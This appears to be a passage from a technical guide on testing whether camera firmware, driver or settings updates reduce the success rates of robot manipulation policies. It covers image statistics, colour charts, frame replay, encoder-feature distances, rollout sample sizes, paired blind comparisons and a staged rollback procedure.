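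The script should read the values while the camera is streaming, because they can change at start-up. On a Linux mailing list, Manley (2014) reported that Logitech's C920 webcam temporarily drops out of manual exposure mode as it starts. The picture is then too bright or too dark until a program sets the controls again. FreeBSD's *uvideo add quirks for Logitech C920 webcams* works around the fault by saving the control values when the camera is connected and restoring them once streaming begins. If a team recorded its demonstrations with the fault present, such a fix would produce images at an exposure that is missing from the training data.

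isyed1, in *Control v4l2 camera parameters*, describes exposure settings that had no effect on recordings made with an NVIDIA Jetson computer. A reply explains that Jetson drivers usually power the camera off between uses, so the settings do not persist.

The image can change even when a complete log of control values stays the same. copyleftdev's *V4L2 Controls*, a guide to a Facecam webcam, lists noise reduction and metering mode among the settings that Linux's standard camera interface cannot access. New firmware could also change the effect of an existing control value.

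### Image statistics and a test chart

The next check compares live images with the training recordings. Useful measures include mean brightness, contrast, saturation and the ratios of red and blue to green. For each one, a script can calculate

z = (today's mean − training mean) / s

where s is the standard deviation between training episodes. A z of 4 would put today's images outside nearly everything in the training set.

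Colour ratios can reveal changes that barely affect brightness. In Cowling's training images from the front camera, red averaged 1.047 times green and blue 0.967 times green. Swapping red and blue would exchange these ratios but lower the mean luma by only about 1.5%.

The comparison works best on first frames, when the arm is in its starting position. Saving some uncompressed frames also helps. Cowling could not measure sensor noise because video compression had removed most of the grain from the recordings.

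These statistics can shift because the camera changed or because the room did. Photographing a colour chart under a fixed lamp separates the two causes. If the chart's colours change while the lamp, chart and mount stay the same, the camera is the likely cause. If the chart looks the same but the workspace images have shifted, the cause is more likely the room light or the objects. A light meter can confirm that the lamp has not dimmed. Taking several photographs before the update, removing and replacing the chart each time, shows how much the values vary when the camera has not changed.

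The pattern of changes on the chart can narrow the cause further.

| Change on the chart | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All greys change by the same factor in linear light | Exposure or gain |
| Dark and light greys change by different factors | Tone curve or black level |
| Greys take on a tint | White balance |
| Greys stay the same but colours shift | Colour matrix |
| Red patches turn blue | Channel order |
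| Patches look grainier or smoother | Gain or denoising |
| Patch edges gain or lose bright fringes | Sharpening |
| The chart's corners move | Crop, lens correction or mount |

In the earlier grey-patch example, for instance, a new tone curve brightened one grey and darkened another.

Chart photographs show the camera after its automatic loops have settled. A team can test how the loops react by sliding a white card into view before and after the update and comparing how far and how quickly the table darkens in the images. It can test for delay by commanding a small, sudden arm movement and timing how long the movement takes to appear there.

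### Replaying stored frames

If an update affects only the computer's software, a team can run the old and new versions on the same saved RAW or uncompressed frames and compare the resulting pixels. If the camera sends JPEG, the team can save the original compressed files so that the test includes the decoder.

*ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that looks for faults in a phone app's pipeline by running the same data through it and a reference pipeline, then comparing the output of each step. The first step where the outputs differ shows where the fault begins. If two images differ, one test swaps the red and blue channels in one of them and compares again. If the images now match, the channels were in the wrong order.

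In the team's tests on image classifiers, using a different resizing method changed accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points. Swapping the colour channels lowered it by 7 to 19 points, and using the wrong normalisation range lowered it by up to about 20. The wrong range may only make the picture look washed out, so the model still seems to work.

Hwang and colleagues used a similar check on their own LIBERO test program. For two policies, the program's first frames matched those from the original developers' code pixel for pixel. With one of these policies, τ0-VLA, the two programs gave the same outcome in 196 of 200 episodes.

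If the pixels differ, the team can run the policy on both versions and compare the predicted actions. Many policies generate actions from random noise, so both runs need the same random seed. A large difference is a warning, but a small one does not prove that the update is safe, because Lu found that changes in actions were a poor predictor of success.

Replay cannot test new firmware, because the stored frames have already passed through the old firmware. An ordinary camera cannot take them back and process them again. The pipeline can be written as

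x = h(c(s))

where s is the scene, c the processing inside the camera and h the software on the computer. Replay keeps the stored c(s) and compares the old and new versions of h, so a change in c has no effect on the result.

How much replay tests depends on where the ISP runs. On a Raspberry Pi, h includes the ISP, so replaying RAW frames also tests demosaicing, colour and tone. With an ordinary webcam, replay tests little more than decoding, resizing and normalisation. In both cases, replay can't test how a new auto-exposure rule affects capture, because each stored frame's exposure is already fixed.

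For firmware, the closest substitute is to photograph the same still scene before and after the update, with the arm parked and the camera mount untouched.

### Comparing the policy's image features

Hwang and colleagues measured how much a new setup changes the features that a policy's own image encoder produces. The encoder describes each image as a list of numbers, averaged over the image. The team compared 20 pairs of first frames from the old and new setups, matched by task and starting position:

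d = (1/J) · Σ [1 − cos(f(xⱼ, new), f(xⱼ, old))]

Here f gives the encoder's features, J is the number of pairs, and cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). Identical features have a distance of 0. The features (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, so their distance is 0.04.

The team calculated the rank correlation between this distance and the change in success. A value of −1 would mean that larger distances always went with larger losses. To test the distance as an alarm, the team also fitted a pass/fail threshold on all setups but one and used it to predict whether the remaining setup caused a significant drop. The last column shows how often always guessing the more common outcome would have been right.

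| Policy | Setups | Correlation | Threshold correct | Constant guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 63 | −0.76 | 87% | 79% |
| π0.5 | 54 | −0.55 | 76% | 91% |
| OpenVLA | 31 | 0.02 | 61% | 94% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 49 | −0.54 | 69% | 80% |
| τ0-VLA | 49 | −0.61 | 76% | 80% |

The distance ranked setups by risk fairly well for four policies, but as a pass/fail test it beat the constant guess only for X-VLA. The constant guess was hard to beat because most setups were harmful. For example, OpenVLA's success dropped in 29 of its 31 setups. Routine updates are probably harmless more often, so these accuracy figures may not apply to them.

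OpenVLA's result may reflect its lack of a wrist camera. For the other policies, the useful signal came from the wrist view, and distances from the third-person view barely ranked the setups for three of those policies. Features can change without affecting the robot's actions, and problems such as delay cannot be seen in first frames. Hwang and colleagues recommend using the measure to decide which setups to test first. Their setups differed in gripper, arm, camera position, controller and lighting, but not in firmware or image processing.

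*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure that does not need matched scenes. It compares each new image with the most similar training images and flags the new image if the distance is too large. The team sets the threshold so that the share of normal images flagged equals the policy's normal failure rate. If a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, 35% of normal images are flagged. If a change raises the flagged share to 60%, the predicted success rate is 40%.

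The team tested two policies on a real robot under 12 changes, including red, green and blue lighting. With real images, the rank correlations between predicted and actual success were 0.6 and 0.8. The predictions were off by about 20 percentage points on average, too much to distinguish a 90% success rate from a 75% one. Measuring each real success rate with only about 20 trials contributed to that error.

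Monitoring the policy while it runs is not yet a reliable alternative. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a monitor on OpenVLA's internal activity. When a black rectangle covered part of the image, the monitor was good at telling the moments before a failure from earlier ones, but it raised 3.32 warnings per episode with normal images. The paper reports no failures in 100 episodes with shifted colours, so the monitor could not be tested there. The policy failed in 43 of 100 episodes with normal images, so the absence of failures is odd and may be a recording error.

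### How many rollouts are enough?

A few rollouts can catch a large drop in a policy's success rate, but they often miss a small one. Suppose a policy normally succeeds 90% of the time and the team stops if two or more of five attempts fail. This rule would catch a fall to 20% success 99% of the time, but a fall to 80% only 26% of the time. If the success rate hadn't changed, the rule would still raise a false alarm 8% of the time.

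For smaller losses, an approximate formula gives the number of rollouts needed in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ (80% power).

- From 70% to 40%: 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.09 ≈ 39
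- From 90% to 80%: 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 196

At Cowling's pace of 30 seconds per attempt and 20 seconds per reset, the first comparison takes just over an hour and the second about five and a half hours.

The choice of statistical test also matters. In Cowling's simulations, Fisher's exact test, which is stricter in small samples, detected the fall from 70% to 40% only 72% of the time with 40 rollouts per condition. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 50 rollouts per condition. With ten, the test detected the fall only 12% of the time. Ten is the most common number of real trials per condition in the robot-hand papers surveyed by *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026).

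An update may be harmful even if a test finds no statistically significant drop in success rate. If a policy succeeds in 36 of 40 attempts before an update and 34 of 40 after it, a simple 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from about 20 percentage points worse to 10 points better.

### Comparing old and new settings fairly

Pairing can reduce the number of rollouts. The robot attempts the task from the same starting position with the old and new settings, and the analysis uses only the pairs with different outcomes. If d is the share of such pairs and Δ the difference in success, the number of pairs needed is about

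n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²))² / Δ²

To detect a fall in success rate from 90% to 80%, the team needs about 110 pairs of rollouts if the outcomes differ in 14% of pairs. If the outcomes are unrelated, they differ in 26% of pairs and the team needs about 200 pairs, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of rollouts. To detect a fall from 70% to 50% when outcomes differ in 30% of pairs, the team needs about 56 pairs, or 112 rollouts, compared with about 180 rollouts without pairing. Small effects take many rollouts to detect even with pairing. *PhAIL* (2026) estimates that detecting a five-point difference takes 600 to 1,500 rollouts for each combination of model and object.

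Pairing works best when little else varies. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) gave both versions of a policy the same starting conditions and random seed, then applied McNemar's test. With b pairs that fail only with the new setting and c that fail only with the old one, the exact form is

p = 2 · Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c)

where i runs from 0 to the smaller of b and c. If b is 10 and c is 2, p is 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 4096, or about 0.04.

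Alternating the settings within one session helps keep other changes from distorting the comparison. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested a shirt-folding policy before and after a laboratory reorganisation. From the same starting conditions, its successes fell from 13 of 20 to 0 of 8. If the team had also updated the camera that week, they could easily have blamed the update for the drop. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) avoids this problem by running every version in random order from one starting position before moving to the next position. Gradual changes in light or wear then affect all versions about equally.

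Exposure settings are easy to alternate, but reinstalling firmware before every attempt is impractical. A team could instead run blocks of attempts in the order old, new, new, old. If the light rises steadily during the test, both versions are still tested under the same average light.

Blind scoring prevents the scorer's expectations from affecting borderline decisions. In *Mulligan* (2026), the policies ran under anonymous labels on a shuffled list of starting positions. For a camera test, the scorer also should not see the live picture, since its colours could reveal the setting. As a second check, separate reviewers in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) rescored about 27% of nearly 2,700 real rollouts and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them.

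The team should keep the instruction text and the number of actions between camera images the same in every rollout. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) found that changing either can substantially change the success rate. The rollouts should also include some new object positions, because a policy that relies on remembered positions could pass a test with a faulty camera. In the same paper, X-VLA succeeded from about 98% of LIBERO's standard object positions but only 22% of positions 4 to 12 cm away, where another model usually succeeded.

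Adding rollouts until the result becomes significant increases the risk of a false alarm. Sequential tests allow early stopping without this problem. The method in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that its method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests, and that scoring partial progress distinguished policies sooner than scoring only success or failure.

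### A staged procedure for updates

No study described here has tested a complete procedure for updating a robot's camera or driver. The order below is a recommendation, with the quick checks first.

1. Save the old firmware, software and settings, and confirm that the old firmware can be reinstalled. Take the chart photographs, still-scene pictures and stored frames while the old version is running.
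2. Decide on the largest acceptable loss of success and the results that will trigger a rollback.
3. Update one component on one robot, and turn off automatic updates on the others.
4. Read the settings back while the camera is streaming. Then repeat the chart, white-card and delay tests, and replay stored frames if the computer's software changed. For a replacement camera, check its position and angle first.
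5. Run about five rollouts with a person at the emergency stop.
6. Run a paired, blind comparison large enough to detect the loss chosen in step 2.
7. Update the remaining robots in small groups, and keep one on the old version for comparison.

A team can skip step 6 if the update changed only image software on the computer, replay gives identical pixels, and the delay is unchanged. If the checks reveal an unexplained difference, or the rollouts cannot rule out an unacceptable loss, it is safer to roll back or keep testing on that one robot.

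A rollback also needs checking, because reinstalling old firmware may reset the camera's controls. Repeating step 4 shows whether the images match the old ones again. A rollback can't fix a broken camera, so it helps to keep a spare of the same model that has already passed these tests.
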